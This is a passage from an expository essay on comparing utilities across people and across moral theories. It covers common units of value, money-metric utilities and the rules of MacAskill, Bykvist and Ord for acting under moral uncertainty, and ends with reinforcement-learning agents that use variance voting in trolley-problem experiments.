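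One virtual commodity adds the same number of dollars to Una's and Vic's incomes. It is the unit for both if each person's utility equals their own income. Another multiplies both incomes by *e*ᵗ. It is the unit if their utilities are ln(*c*), because ln(*e*ᵗ*c*) = ln(*c*) + *t*. If we know only that each wants a higher income, either commodity can serve as the unit. The reform that gives Una $100 and takes $300 from Vic lowers the total by 200 if we measure in dollars, but raises it by 0.007 if we measure in proportional changes.

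Every utility function has a unit of this kind, but a group of people may not be able to share one. For each person, we list how fast her utility rises with each feature of the social state, such as the quantity of a good. Subject to a mild technical condition, the group can share a unit if and only if, at every social state, no multipliers that add up to 1 make the weighted sum of these lists zero. The multipliers may be positive or negative. Such multipliers would rule out a common unit because one more unit would have to raise everyone's utility at a rate of 1, so the weighted sum of the rates would be 1, but the multipliers make it zero.

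Sometimes people's preferences rule out a common unit, whichever utility functions we choose. When three people divide a fixed sum of money, for example, no change benefits all of them, so nothing can serve as a good that everybody wants.

Where there is a common unit, Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner must add utilities if she satisfies four conditions:

1. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number, or adding a separate constant to each person's, does not change her ranking.
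2. Her ranking of two states depends only on people's utilities in those two states.
3. She prefers any state that is better for someone and worse for nobody.
4. It makes no difference to her who is who.

With two people, we can see why states with equal sums of utility must tie. Suppose state *x* is better than *y* by 3 for Una and worse by 3 for Vic. We can add constants so that their utilities are 3 and 0 in *x* and 0 and 3 in *y*. If the planner preferred *x*, she would also have to prefer it after Una and Vic swapped utility functions. But *x* would then give them 0 and 3, as *y* did before, so she would have to prefer each pattern to the other.

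The result depends heavily on the first condition, because it stops the planner from using information about who is worse off to begin with. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off person would reject it. Caradonna and Raines also do not claim that equal numbers correspond to equal amounts of happiness. A common unit makes it coherent to treat utility differences as comparable, but a planner still has to choose a unit when there are several.

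### Three familiar rules in different units

The choice of unit separates three of the best-known ways to combine preferences over lotteries: Harsanyi's weighted sum, range normalization and the Nash rule.

Suppose a planner will give Wes and Xia the same income, which will be $100, $1,000 or $10 million. If we assign the lowest income utility 0 and the highest utility 1, the middle income has utility 0.2 for Wes and 0.9 for Xia, who is more averse to risk. The planner can choose $1,000 for certain or a coin toss between $100 and $10 million.

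| One unit of the virtual commodity | Value of the middle income | Value of the coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moved from the lowest income to the highest | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.10 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 | middle income |
| Probability moved from the lowest income to the middle | 0.2/0.2 + 0.9/0.9 = 2.00 | 0.5/0.2 + 0.5/0.9 = 3.06 | coin toss |
| Proportional rise in the probability of every income except the lowest | ln 0.2 + ln 0.9 = −1.71 | ln 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −1.39 | coin toss |

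Moving probability from the lowest income to the highest adds the same amount to everyone's zero-one utility, so this unit gives range normalization. Using another probability shift that everyone likes as the unit gives a different weighted sum. On this account, Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open because there are many such shifts. The proportional change multiplies each person's expected utility above the worst prize by the same factor, so it adds the same amount to the logarithm of that utility. Adding these logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the utilities, which is the Nash rule with the worst prize as the disagreement point.

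If a society's preferences are varied enough, these units and mixtures of them are the only ones possible. Caradonna and Raines see this as a partial answer to the objection, made by Sen and Weymark among others, that Harsanyi had no good reason to add expected utilities in particular. Expected utilities and their logarithms can share a unit, but most other transformations, such as square roots, can't. The answer is about measurement, however, and doesn't show that expected utility measures well-being.

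### Adding money-metric utilities

We can convert anyone's utility into dollars by fixing a set of reference prices and asking how much she would have to spend at those prices to be as well off as she is now. Economists call this amount her money-metric utility. Paul Samuelson, who helped develop the measure, called adding these amounts across people a "perversion", even though they are all in dollars.

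A tax example from Caradonna and Raines shows what can go wrong. Three households buy two goods, each currently priced at 1. Tax A raises the price of the first good by 43% and tax B raises the price of the second by 59%. To a first approximation, each tax brings in one unit of revenue. The reference prices are 2 for the first good and 1 for the second. The common unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes.

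| Household | Income | Share spent on first good | Loss from A, common unit | Loss from B, common unit | Loss from A, money metric | Loss from B, money metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20% | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Second | 1 | 50% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Third | 2 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| Total | | | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1.55 | 1.31 |

Tax A is better in the common unit, but tax B is better when we add money-metric utilities. The money-metric utilities also fail the test for a common unit. When each household has one unit of each good, the multipliers 6, −9 and 4 add up to 1, and the sum of the rates weighted by them is zero.

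The third household accounts for the reversal. It has twice the income of the others, so each dollar it loses counts half as much as theirs in the proportional unit. In the money metric, its dollars count at 1.67, compared with 1.11 for the first household and 1.33 for the second, because the good it mostly buys is expensive at the reference prices, which nobody faces. If we added the dollars that households lose at current prices, the taxes would tie, since both raise the same revenue. The example is strong evidence against adding money-metric utilities, but it doesn't prove that tax A is fairer, which depends on whether a 1% loss should count equally for rich and poor households.

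### People who need the good more, or don't want it

Every version of the rule assumes that the standard good matters equally to everyone at the reference position. The clearest counterexamples are people who care little about the good. Suppose a monk values an extra dollar, compared with everything else he cares about, at a thousandth of what his neighbours do. Dividing by that value multiplies his other preferences by a thousand relative to theirs, so his mild preference about the colour of the town hall doors outweighs hundreds of his neighbours' strong ones. If he has no use for money at all, his divisor is zero and the rule gives no answer. If he would rather not have money, the divisor is negative and the rule reverses his preferences. Caradonna and Raines exclude the last two cases because they require everyone to want more of a common unit.

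This also gives people a reason to pretend they don't want the good. Posner and Weyl's scheme discourages this by making people pay for their votes, but it can't help if the monk really is indifferent to money.

Unequal need causes the opposite problem. Suppose Gita has to spend the first $15,000 of her income on dialysis, and what is left benefits her as much as the same amount would benefit Hugo, who has no medical costs. If each has an income of $20,000, she has $5,000 left to live on. Scaling both people at an income of $20,000 makes an extra dollar count equally for them. If we instead scale at $20,000 after medical costs, Gita's utility is 20,000 ln(*c* − 15,000), and an extra dollar counts four times as much for her as for Hugo. This seems the better answer, but to reach it we had to judge, without help from the rule, that dialysis is a need rather than an expensive taste.

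The poverty-line scale has a similar difficulty. Fleurbaey and Zuber cite evidence that illness makes people more averse to risk. Above the poverty line, their rule then gives sick people less money than healthy ones. They concede that this may seem harsh, but reply that many utilitarian rules also penalize the sick at high incomes if illness has this effect.

Disability raises the same issue for the full-health year. If a person's disability limits her quality of life to 0.7, saving her life for ten years produces 7 QALYs, whereas saving someone who can return to full health produces 10. Franklin, in *Calibrating QALYs to Respect Equality of Persons*, proposes to define full quality of life as the best health prospect that the particular person can achieve. Each of the two would then gain 10 QALYs. Replacing a common reference position with each person's own protects the worse-off person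 here, but has the opposite effect with Negishi weights, so neither kind of position is always better for the disadvantaged.

Similar doubts arise if we scale ethical theories by a case they share, such as saving one life, since the theories may disagree about how much that case matters. With people, a standard good works best when they have similar needs for it and little else is at stake. Gonczarowski and Segev mention travel time, which researchers add up across all drivers to compare traffic patterns. A minute is a reasonable unit for ordinary commuters, but a poor one if some of the cars are ambulances.

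## Equal variance across ethical theories

A person who is unsure which ethical theory is true can treat that uncertainty much as she would uncertainty about the weather. She scores each option according to every theory she takes seriously, multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. This method is called maximizing expected choice-worthiness, and its totals are meaningful only if the theories share a unit.

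In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) gives the example of Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug and three patients: a man called Greg and two chimpanzees. The whole vial would completely cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. If she splits the drug three ways, Greg recovers almost completely and each chimpanzee recovers halfway. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

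| Option | Chimpanzees don't count | Chimpanzees count fully | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Greg | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| All to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

(MacAskill's table gives the first option 0 if chimpanzees count, but Greg's cure would still be worth 100.) Splitting the drug has the highest expected score, although neither view ranks it first. The common unit is easy to find here because both views value Greg's health equally. Susan could get the unit badly wrong and still choose correctly, since splitting remains best if we multiply the second view's scores by any number between 1/99 and 99.

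### Matching theories at a case they share

The same method gives very different results for average and total utilitarianism, which rank populations by average and total well-being respectively. Suppose we match the two theories in a world with one inhabitant, where an extra unit of well-being raises the average and the total equally. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whom *Moral Uncertainty* cites, considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, it falls by 0.5 and the total rises by 6 billion. A person should then adopt the policy unless her credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in 12 billion.

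Now suppose we match the theories in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people. An extra unit for one person raises the average by only 1/10¹⁰⁰, so we multiply the average theory's scores by 10¹⁰⁰. The policy's cost becomes 5 × 10⁹⁹, compared with a benefit of 6 × 10⁹. Average utilitarianism therefore determines her choice unless her credence in it is below about 10⁻⁹⁰. Matching at 12 billion people would make the stakes equal in this decision, but not in decisions about other populations.

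Theories can also agree about a comparison without agreeing on a unit. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli proposed matching two theories at a point where both assign the same ratio between two differences in value. Utilitarians and prioritarians (who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off) can agree that saving a second person's life adds as much as saving the first, if both people would gain the same years. Suppose each has lived 16 years and would live nine more, and a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Saving one person is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. If each has lived 64 years instead, saving one is worth √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second. Sepielli withdrew the proposal because of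 this inconsistency.

A third example, from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, involves a near-absolute ban on lying, which permits a lie only if it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Suppose a person has 0.0001% credence in the ban and is otherwise a utilitarian. If both theories value a life equally, lying to save *n* lives has an expected score of

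*n* − 0.000001 × 10¹⁰⁰ = *n* − 10⁹⁴.

She should therefore tell the truth even if a lie would save everybody on Earth. If we keep her credences the same but instead assume that a lie is equally bad under each theory, and that the utilitarian counts it as a hundredth as bad as a death, she should lie to save one person.

### When equal variance applies

Equalizing the variance of the theories' scores avoids having to choose a shared case. For example, a reference set might contain four equally weighted outcomes, in which the population is 6 or 24 billion and average happiness is 1 or 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.25 for the average theory's scores and about 8 billion for the total theory's. After normalization, Hedden's policy lowers the average theory's score by 2 and raises the total theory's by 0.75, so someone who divides her credence between the two theories should adopt it only if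 her credence in the total theory is above 73%.

The ban on lying also loses most of its weight. If half the options in the reference set involve lying, as in the earlier case of the murderer at the door, lying to save one life is right if the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores is below about 500,000 lives.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord do not recommend equal variance for every pair of theories. They choose a rule according to what the theories have in common:

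- If the theories' differences in choice-worthiness share a unit, they maximize expected choice-worthiness in that unit, even if one theory's stakes are far larger.
- If the theories only rank the options, they use the Borda rule.
- If each theory fixes the ratios between its own differences (an interval scale), but there is no fact about how one theory's unit compares with another's, they equalize variance.

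If the theories really do value a life equally, and this is not just a convenient assumption, the book's rule therefore leaves the enormous stakes of the ban on lying in place. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord allow that one might rescale even theories whose stakes can be compared, to stop an improbable theory from determining every choice.

The book defends its stricter position with an analogy. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had ruled this out, even a small chance of it would have dominated any calculation about the test, but that was no reason to treat the destruction of the planet as less bad. Similarly, the book argues that if a moral theory really has more at stake in a decision, its stakes should count for more.

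This also explains their reply to the objection that fairness is owed to people, not theories. They agree that we can't use fairness to find out how two theories compare. But if there is no fact about which theory's stakes are larger, then equalizing them doesn't understate either theory's stakes, and we still need a way to decide that doesn't favour one theory. This reply justifies some neutral procedure, but it gives no reason to use equal variance when we have even rough evidence about how the theories compare.

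### Theories with the same structure and different stakes

An account of how theories really compare is structural if it uses only the pattern of their scores, as equal variance does. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject all structural accounts because such accounts rule out seemingly reasonable beliefs about the stakes.

Suppose two forms of utilitarianism agree about humans, but only one counts animals, and it values an animal's life at half a human's. There are three possible worlds: an empty one, one with 100 humans, and one with 100 humans and 800 animals. The first theory, which counts only humans, scores them 0, 100 and 100, and the second scores them 0, 100 and 500. It seems natural to give a human life the same value on both theories. Equalizing the variance instead makes it worth 4.6 times as much on the first theory as on the second, so someone who came to care about animals would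 have to conclude that humans matter less than she had thought.

Equal variance can also override a person's views about how to weigh one value against another. Abel is unsure whether only pleasure matters, only achievement matters, or both do, but he is certain of the exchange rate between them if both matter. The pleasure-only theory scores three options 100, 0 and 50, and the achievement-only theory scores them 0, 200 and 100. If he gives these two theories equal credence, the second option is best at his exchange rate. Equal variance halves the achievement scores, so the two theories together rank all three options equally.

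In the opposite case, another character, Beth, believes that pleasure and achievement could not be weighed against each other even if both mattered. A structural account still gives an exchange rate between the two theories.

The most direct objection concerns what MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call amplified theories, which have the same structure as another theory but higher stakes throughout. In one example, Sophie first thinks that her friends' welfare matters more than strangers', and later decides that everybody's matters equally. She might think that friendship never added any value, which lowers her friends to the level of strangers, or that she should regard everyone as a friend, which raises strangers to the level of friends. Both views rank every gamble the same way.

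Suppose friends originally counted ten times as much as strangers. Sophie can help a stranger by breaking a promise, and the help is worth 1 on the first view and 10 on the second. She has 80% credence in a theory on which breaking the promise is wrong by 1 unit. She should keep the promise if her other 20% is in the first view, because 0.2 is less than 0.8, but break it if the 20% is in the second, because 2 is more than 0.8. Equal variance gives the two views the same scale, so it can't distinguish these cases.

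Someone could object that if a moral theory is only a ranking of options and gambles, two theories that agree on every ranking are the same theory, so there is only one view here. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that the views differ in why an act is wrong. On the second view, killing a stranger both destroys something of value and betrays a relationship. The views also make different attitudes fitting, since Sophie has reason to be disappointed if her friends matter less than she thought, but not if strangers matter more. These differences seem real, but they don't establish the factor of ten, which comes from Sophie's original view.

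MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord conclude that names such as "utilitarianism" cover many theories with different stakes, and that we should divide our credence among them. This makes more theories comparable, so equal variance is needed in fewer cases. It also gives high-stakes versions a lot of influence. If Sophie has 99% credence that the multiplier on a theory's stakes is 1 and 1% that it is a million, the average multiplier is about 10,000. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that very large multipliers deserve much less credence than modest ones, but they will still dominate unless credence falls faster than the multiplier grows.

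### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is the problem that a theory with enormous stakes can determine what a person should do even if they have very little credence in it. In the book's example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a mildly harmful lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism, under which saving the ten lives is worth 10 and the lie is worth −0.01, but he has a little credence in an absolute ban on lying. If a lie is infinitely bad under the ban, any credence in the ban above zero means he should not lie.

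Ross suggested either accepting this conclusion or giving such theories zero or infinitesimal credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both suggestions. Zero credence would mean no evidence could change Doug's mind, and even infinitesimal credence seems overconfident when philosophers such as Kant have apparently held absolutist views. Accepting the conclusion doesn't give a usable rule either, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have a chance of being infinitely bad, and expected choice-worthiness no longer ranks them.

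Equal variance does not solve the problem of infinite stakes, since an infinite score has no finite variance. The book's main answer is that infinite stakes are a problem under any kind of uncertainty. For example, a person might have some credence that going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife. This is a fair defence of treating moral uncertainty like other uncertainty, but it leaves Doug without advice.

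The book also suggests treating the ban as a mere ranking of options, so that the Borda rule applies and the ban has no infinite score. Another suggestion is to divide Doug's credence between two ways of comparing the theories. Suppose the ban ranks acts first by how much lying they involve and uses lives saved only to break ties. On one comparison, the theories agree about the value of a life, so the utilitarian's reasons only break ties. On the other, they agree about the badness of a lie, so the utilitarian's reasons count at the higher level, where saving the ten people outweighs the lie by 999 to 1. Doug should then lie if he has at least 1/999 as much credence in this second version of utilitarianism as in the ban. (The book gives 1/99, which fits a lie with a disvalue of 0.1.) This suggestion lets Doug lie, but only because a second theory with very high stakes outweighs the ban.

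### Theories that only rank options

Many people have some credence in theories that rank options without specifying how much better one is than another. One way to include these theories is to combine theories in stages, beginning with those that share a unit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show how this can go wrong.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (ranking only) | 4/9 | best | middle | worst |
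| Second | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The second and third theories share a unit. Together they give A an average score of 8, B 10 and C 12, so they rank C first with a combined credence of 5/9. The Borda rule then selects C over the first theory's favourite, A. But if the person loses all credence in the second theory, credence in the first rises to 4/7 and in the third to 3/7, and A wins even though the person has become less confident in a theory that favours it.

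Combining the theories in stages ignores how narrowly C won the first stage. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore combine all the theories at once. They use Borda scores for the first theory and give those scores the same variance as the scores of the other two theories on their shared scale. A then wins both before and after the change.

Christian Tarsney found, in correspondence that the book reports, that the problem can return when a person is also uncertain about the facts. Suppose the first theory now scores the options 20, 10 and 0, and the second and third rows describe a single theory in two possible states of the world. If we average that theory's scores over the two states before normalizing, the averages are again 8, 10 and 12. Equal variance stretches this spread of 4 to match the first theory's spread of 20, so C wins. But A wins if the person then rules out the state in which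 that theory favours A.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively respond by first normalizing the scores of outcomes, then averaging over moral and factual uncertainty together. This restores A in both cases. But it applies expected value even to a theory that recommends more caution about risk, which changes part of what that theory recommends.

Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* compares three ways of handling theories with different structures. We can add structure to the poorer theories (as Borda scores do), discard structure from the richer ones, or combine the theories in stages. Tarsney finds notable drawbacks in all three but tentatively defends combining in stages as the least bad, although MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord abandoned their own version of it. Giving every theory a variance hides this choice, because someone must first decide what numbers to give a theory that only ranks options.

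### The missing prior over options

Computing a variance also requires a weight for every option. In the example with four populations, the weights were equal and the populations were ordinary. Suppose we add a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people whose average happiness is 1, and give it a weight of only 10⁻⁵⁰. The standard deviation of the total theory's scores rises from 8 billion to about 10⁷⁵, while the average theory's hardly changes. The person then rejects Hedden's policy unless their credence in average utilitarianism is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Giving the added world even this tiny weight therefore produces the same result as matching the theories at an enormous population.

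In his earlier paper on the Borda rule, Tarsney doubted that any natural way of weighting options would keep the results from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the same weights for variance, so his doubt applies there too. He prefers a voting method called the uncovered set, which compares options in pairs. It avoids the weights but ignores how much better one option is than another.

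Two lines of research in economics, both cited in Pivato's (2021) review of *Moral Uncertainty*, bear on equal variance. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler model a person who has several priors and judges each option by the least favourable one. Such a person has several variances for each theory. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø study people who know that they may be unaware of some possibilities. A person who is unaware of some options can't include them in any variance.

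Narrow normalization needs weights only for the options now available, but in Hedden's two-option decision it simply follows the theory with more credence.

### Bargaining between theories

Nick Bostrom and others have proposed treating moral theories as delegates to an imaginary parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop part of this idea by setting voting aside and applying a version of the Nash solution, with credences as the theories' bargaining power. The rule picks the option or lottery that maximizes

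Σ *cᵢ* ln(*uᵢ* − *dᵢ*),

where *cᵢ* is the credence in theory *i*, *uᵢ* is its score for the agreement and *dᵢ* is its score at the disagreement point. Like the unweighted Nash rule, it does not depend on the parties' units.

Candidates for the disagreement point include each theory's worst option and Armstrong's random dictator, which follows one theory, drawn with probability equal to its credence. Which one is used can change the result. Suppose two equally credible theories give three options the scores (10, 0), (8, 3) and (0, 10). With the worst options as the disagreement point, the rule selects a lottery with a 71% chance of the second option, a compromise, and a 29% chance of the third. With the random dictator, the chance of the compromise falls to 67%.

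When there are only two options and the theories disagree about which is better, both starting points lead to the same lottery, in which each theory's preferred option is chosen with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. The option favored by the near-absolute ban on lying would be chosen one time in a million, however high the stakes are according to that theory. This is consistent with the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which describes the approach as somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximizing expected choice-worthiness.

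The drawback of this protection is that the rule, applied to a single decision, also ignores how much each theory has at stake. Suppose two equally credible theories disagree about two decisions. The first theory has 9 at stake in one decision and 1 in the other, and the second theory has the reverse. Bargaining over each decision separately produces two coin tosses, which give each theory an expected total of 5. Bargaining over both together gives each theory its preferred option in the decision where it has more at stake, so each scores 9. Separate bargains therefore have the fault that Gustafsson found in narrow normalization, but a single bargain over all future decisions needs the same prior over decisions as broad variance normalization.

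Broad variance normalization picks the same trade as the joint bargain, but the two methods differ when a resource can be shared. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, published by the Happier Lives Institute, discusses a donor torn between a theory that favours global health charities and one that favours helping the future. One proposal is that she give 60% of her donations to global health, matching her credence in the first theory. If each theory values donations in proportion to their size, the bargaining rule gives the same split. Equal variance sends all the money to global health, because each dollar moved there gains 0.6 and loses 0.4 in credence-weighted value. In a related proposal, Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it, then lets the theories trade. The natural disagreement point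 is then for each theory to spend its own share, although this works better for money than for a choice such as whether to lie.

The earlier version tentatively concluded that maximizing expected choice-worthiness was better than bargaining. In the published paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that bargaining does much of what its supporters hoped, but so does maximizing expected choice-worthiness with a structural comparison between theories. They leave open which is better. Bargaining can't help Sophie distinguish her two views about strangers, because a rule that doesn't depend on units gives the same result for a theory and its amplified version. If her two views do differ in their stakes, both methods leave out a difference she has reason to consider.

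## Variance voting in reinforcement learning agents

A robot usually chooses between single actions, such as turning left or waiting, rather than whole outcomes, and the value of each action depends on what the robot does afterwards. To give moral theories equal variance in such an agent, we first have to decide which values to compute the variance over.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) proposed an answer in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* and tested it in small simulated worlds. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Their agent has a separate reward function for each moral theory and a fixed credence in each theory. They describe the work as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning.

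### The algorithm

For each theory *i*, the agent learns a value *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*). This is the total choice-worthiness, by that theory's standards, of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the agent's actual policy, which is a compromise between the theories. The agent then chooses an action in three steps:

1. It calculates the variance of each theory's values across the *k* actions available in a state, and averages this variance over the states it meets. The square root of the average is the theory's divisor, *σᵢ*.
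2. In the current state, it subtracts the theory's mean value, *μᵢ*(*s*), from each action's value and divides by *σᵢ*.
3. It multiplies the results by the theory's credence, *Cᵢ*, adds them up across theories, and takes the action with the highest total:

Σ *Cᵢ* [*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *μᵢ*(*s*)] / *σᵢ*.

Each theory has one divisor for all states, so this is a broad normalization, and a theory can have more at stake in one state than in another.

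Ecoffet and Lehman derive the divisor from a form of quadratic voting. Suppose each theory has a fixed budget for the whole episode, and its votes in each state must be proportional to its values minus some constant. Subtracting the mean uses the least of the budget. If the theory scales up its votes until it has used the whole budget, its divisor is the square root of the average variance. The derivation assumes a fixed sequence of states, although in practice the sequence depends on the votes.

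The values must also reflect the compromise policy. The standard method, Q-learning, would compute each theory's values as if that theory controlled every later action. In one test, the agent can stop a runaway trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, but must first lie to a guard. With Q-learning, the utilitarian values favour lying because they are calculated as if the push will follow. The deontological theory then often wins the next vote, so the agent lies and saves nobody. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by using SARSA, which updates each value using the action that the compromise policy actually takes next.

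The remaining difficulty is that the divisors determine the policy, but the policy also affects the divisors by determining which states the agent meets. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which the agent never settles. Two equally credible theories, North and South, disagree about the first move, and each has 100 units at stake in it. If the agent goes south, it reaches a state where South has 20 units at stake and North has 4. The average variances are then 1,300 for South and 1,252 for North, so North has the smaller divisor and wins the first move. Going north leads to the mirror image of that state, which gives South the smaller divisor, and the agent switches back to going south. Each theory loses influence over the first move because it has more at stake than the other in the state that follows its preferred move. An even random mixture of the two moves would be stable, and Ecoffet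 and Lehman outline an untested algorithm that might learn it.

### Trolley problems

The main experiments use versions of the trolley problem. A trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent intervenes, and *X* varies from 1 to 10 between episodes. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes.

| Dilemma | Action | Utilitarian | Deontological |
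|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch the trolley towards 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Switch the trolley towards 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |

Ecoffet and Lehman compare variance voting with a method they call Nash voting. Each theory has its own neural network, which casts votes for or against actions from a limited budget and competes with the other networks to maximize its theory's score. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory. Multiplying the budgets instead would make the result depend on whether we count similar theories as one or several. If casting n votes uses n² of the budget, a deontological theory with 40% credence would cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and lose to a utilitarian one with 60%, which would cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77. If the 40% were split equally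 between two deontological variants, they would cast 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes in total and win.

In the classic dilemma, *X* doesn't affect the outcome of Nash voting, because each network spends its whole budget on its preferred action and the theory with more credence wins. When the agent faces two dilemmas in a row with one budget, *X* can affect the outcome, because the networks save votes for the second dilemma if little is at stake in the first.

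Variance voting is sensitive to *X* even in a single dilemma. If we treat the dilemma as one choice, leaving out the agent's individual movements, and average over *X*, the utilitarian divisor is 2.60 and the deontological one is 0.5. Switching then beats doing nothing when the credence in utilitarianism is above 84% for *X* = 2, 51% for *X* = 6 and 37% for *X* = 10. This sensitivity depends on averaging the variance over episodes with different numbers of people. A narrow rule that calculated the variance separately for each value of *X* would also be insensitive to *X*.

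In the double dilemma, switching is a compromise because each theory ranks it second when *X* is above 2. Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts, because the network for a theory with 51% credence can put its whole budget behind its preferred option and win whatever the other network does. The agent sometimes compromised when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks without information about which theory they faced. Variance voting compromised readily. In the simplified calculation, the agent switches at *X* = 6 if its credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 80%, and at *X* = 10 if it is between 14% and 80%.

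These experiments are an early demonstration. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once and barely tuned the settings. Where training was unstable, mostly under Nash voting, they picked the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium. The main contrasts are still credible because they follow from the voting rules themselves.

Ecoffet and Lehman also considered drawing a new random dictator from the theories at each step. They warn that this is dangerous for an agent that acts repeatedly. If a theory with 0.1% credence recommends shutting down the internet forever, the agent has a 63% chance of having done so after 1,000 draws.

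### Adding a disaster

Ecoffet and Lehman then added a third action to the classic dilemma, a "doomsday" worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. It is never the best action under either theory. In many cases, adding it still changed the result of variance voting from switching to doing nothing, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In the simplified calculation, the disaster raises the utilitarian divisor from 2.60 to 139.9, which is 54 times as large. The deontological divisor rises from 0.5 to 4.50, only nine times as large. Utilitarianism therefore loses about five-sixths of its weight relative to deontology.

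| People at risk (*X*) | Utilitarian credence needed to switch | With the disaster available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 6 | 51% | 86% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

The disaster did not affect Nash voting, in which a network need not spend votes against an action that nobody supports.

Deleting actions that every theory rejects would solve this case. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding a third theory that favours doomsday, even one with very little credence, would bring the action back and distort the divisors again.

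The formula's values assume that the agent will follow its usual policy after the next move, and that policy never triggers the disaster. The disaster therefore affects the variance only in states that the agent visits and where a single move would trigger it. Moving the doomsday button a few squares away from the agent's usual path could restore the original decision, even though the agent could still reach the button.

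### Rules that resist extreme theories

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2024) compare four ways of combining theories that already share a scale, so they do not test variance voting. In their example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains one person, and the left room has a 50% chance of containing four. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores entering the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has 1% credence in a deontological theory that scores them −10,000 and −1,000, because entering the left room leaves a person in visible danger, which breaks a duty.

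| Rule | Left room | Right room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choice-worthiness | −100.99 | −11.98 | right |
| Maximin (lowest score from any theory) | −10,000 | −1,000 | right |
| Mean after trimming up to 10% of credence from each end | −1 | −2 | left |
| Median, weighted by credence | −1 | −2 | left |

They call a rule fanatical at level *k* if, for any options and existing theories, we could add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that overrule the rest. Expected choice-worthiness and maximin are fanatical at every level, however small. The trimmed mean is fanatical only above the share it trims, and the median is not fanatical at any level below one half.

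This is easy to satisfy, because a rule passes if there is just one case in which low-credence theories could not take over. Narrow variance voting also passes, because with two options it follows whichever side has more credence, so the robot would enter the left room.

The median's resistance has a serious drawback. Once a theory has more than half the credence, the other theories have no effect on the median, whatever their stakes. Szabo and colleagues therefore suggest that moderate trimming may be the best compromise.

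However, trimming can override unanimous agreement. Suppose option A scores 10, 9 and 8 under three theories with credences of 10%, 45% and 45%, and option B scores 8.95, 8.98 and 7.98. Trimming 10% from each end removes A's score under the first theory, because it is the highest, and leaves an average of 8.5. B's highest and lowest scores come from theories with too much credence to trim, so all three scores remain and average 8.53. B therefore wins, even though A scores higher under every theory.

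### Credences that depend on the action

Variance voting cannot override unanimous agreement in this way once training has settled, because each theory's credence and divisor are the same for every action. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, prove that this guarantee can fail when credences vary between actions. They argue that credences should vary, because some theories are less reliable in some situations. For example, a robot with little time or computing power may predict consequences badly but still follow a simple rule correctly.

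In their example, the left room of a burning hospital contains scarce insulin, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot starts with 60% credence in act utilitarianism and 40% in a two-level theory that uses moral rules where it has them and calculates consequences otherwise. Limited computing power reduces the weight of every evaluation except the two-level theory's score for the right room, which is based on a rule about saving lives. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the following result.

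| | Weight, left | Score, left | Weight, right | Score, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level theory | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

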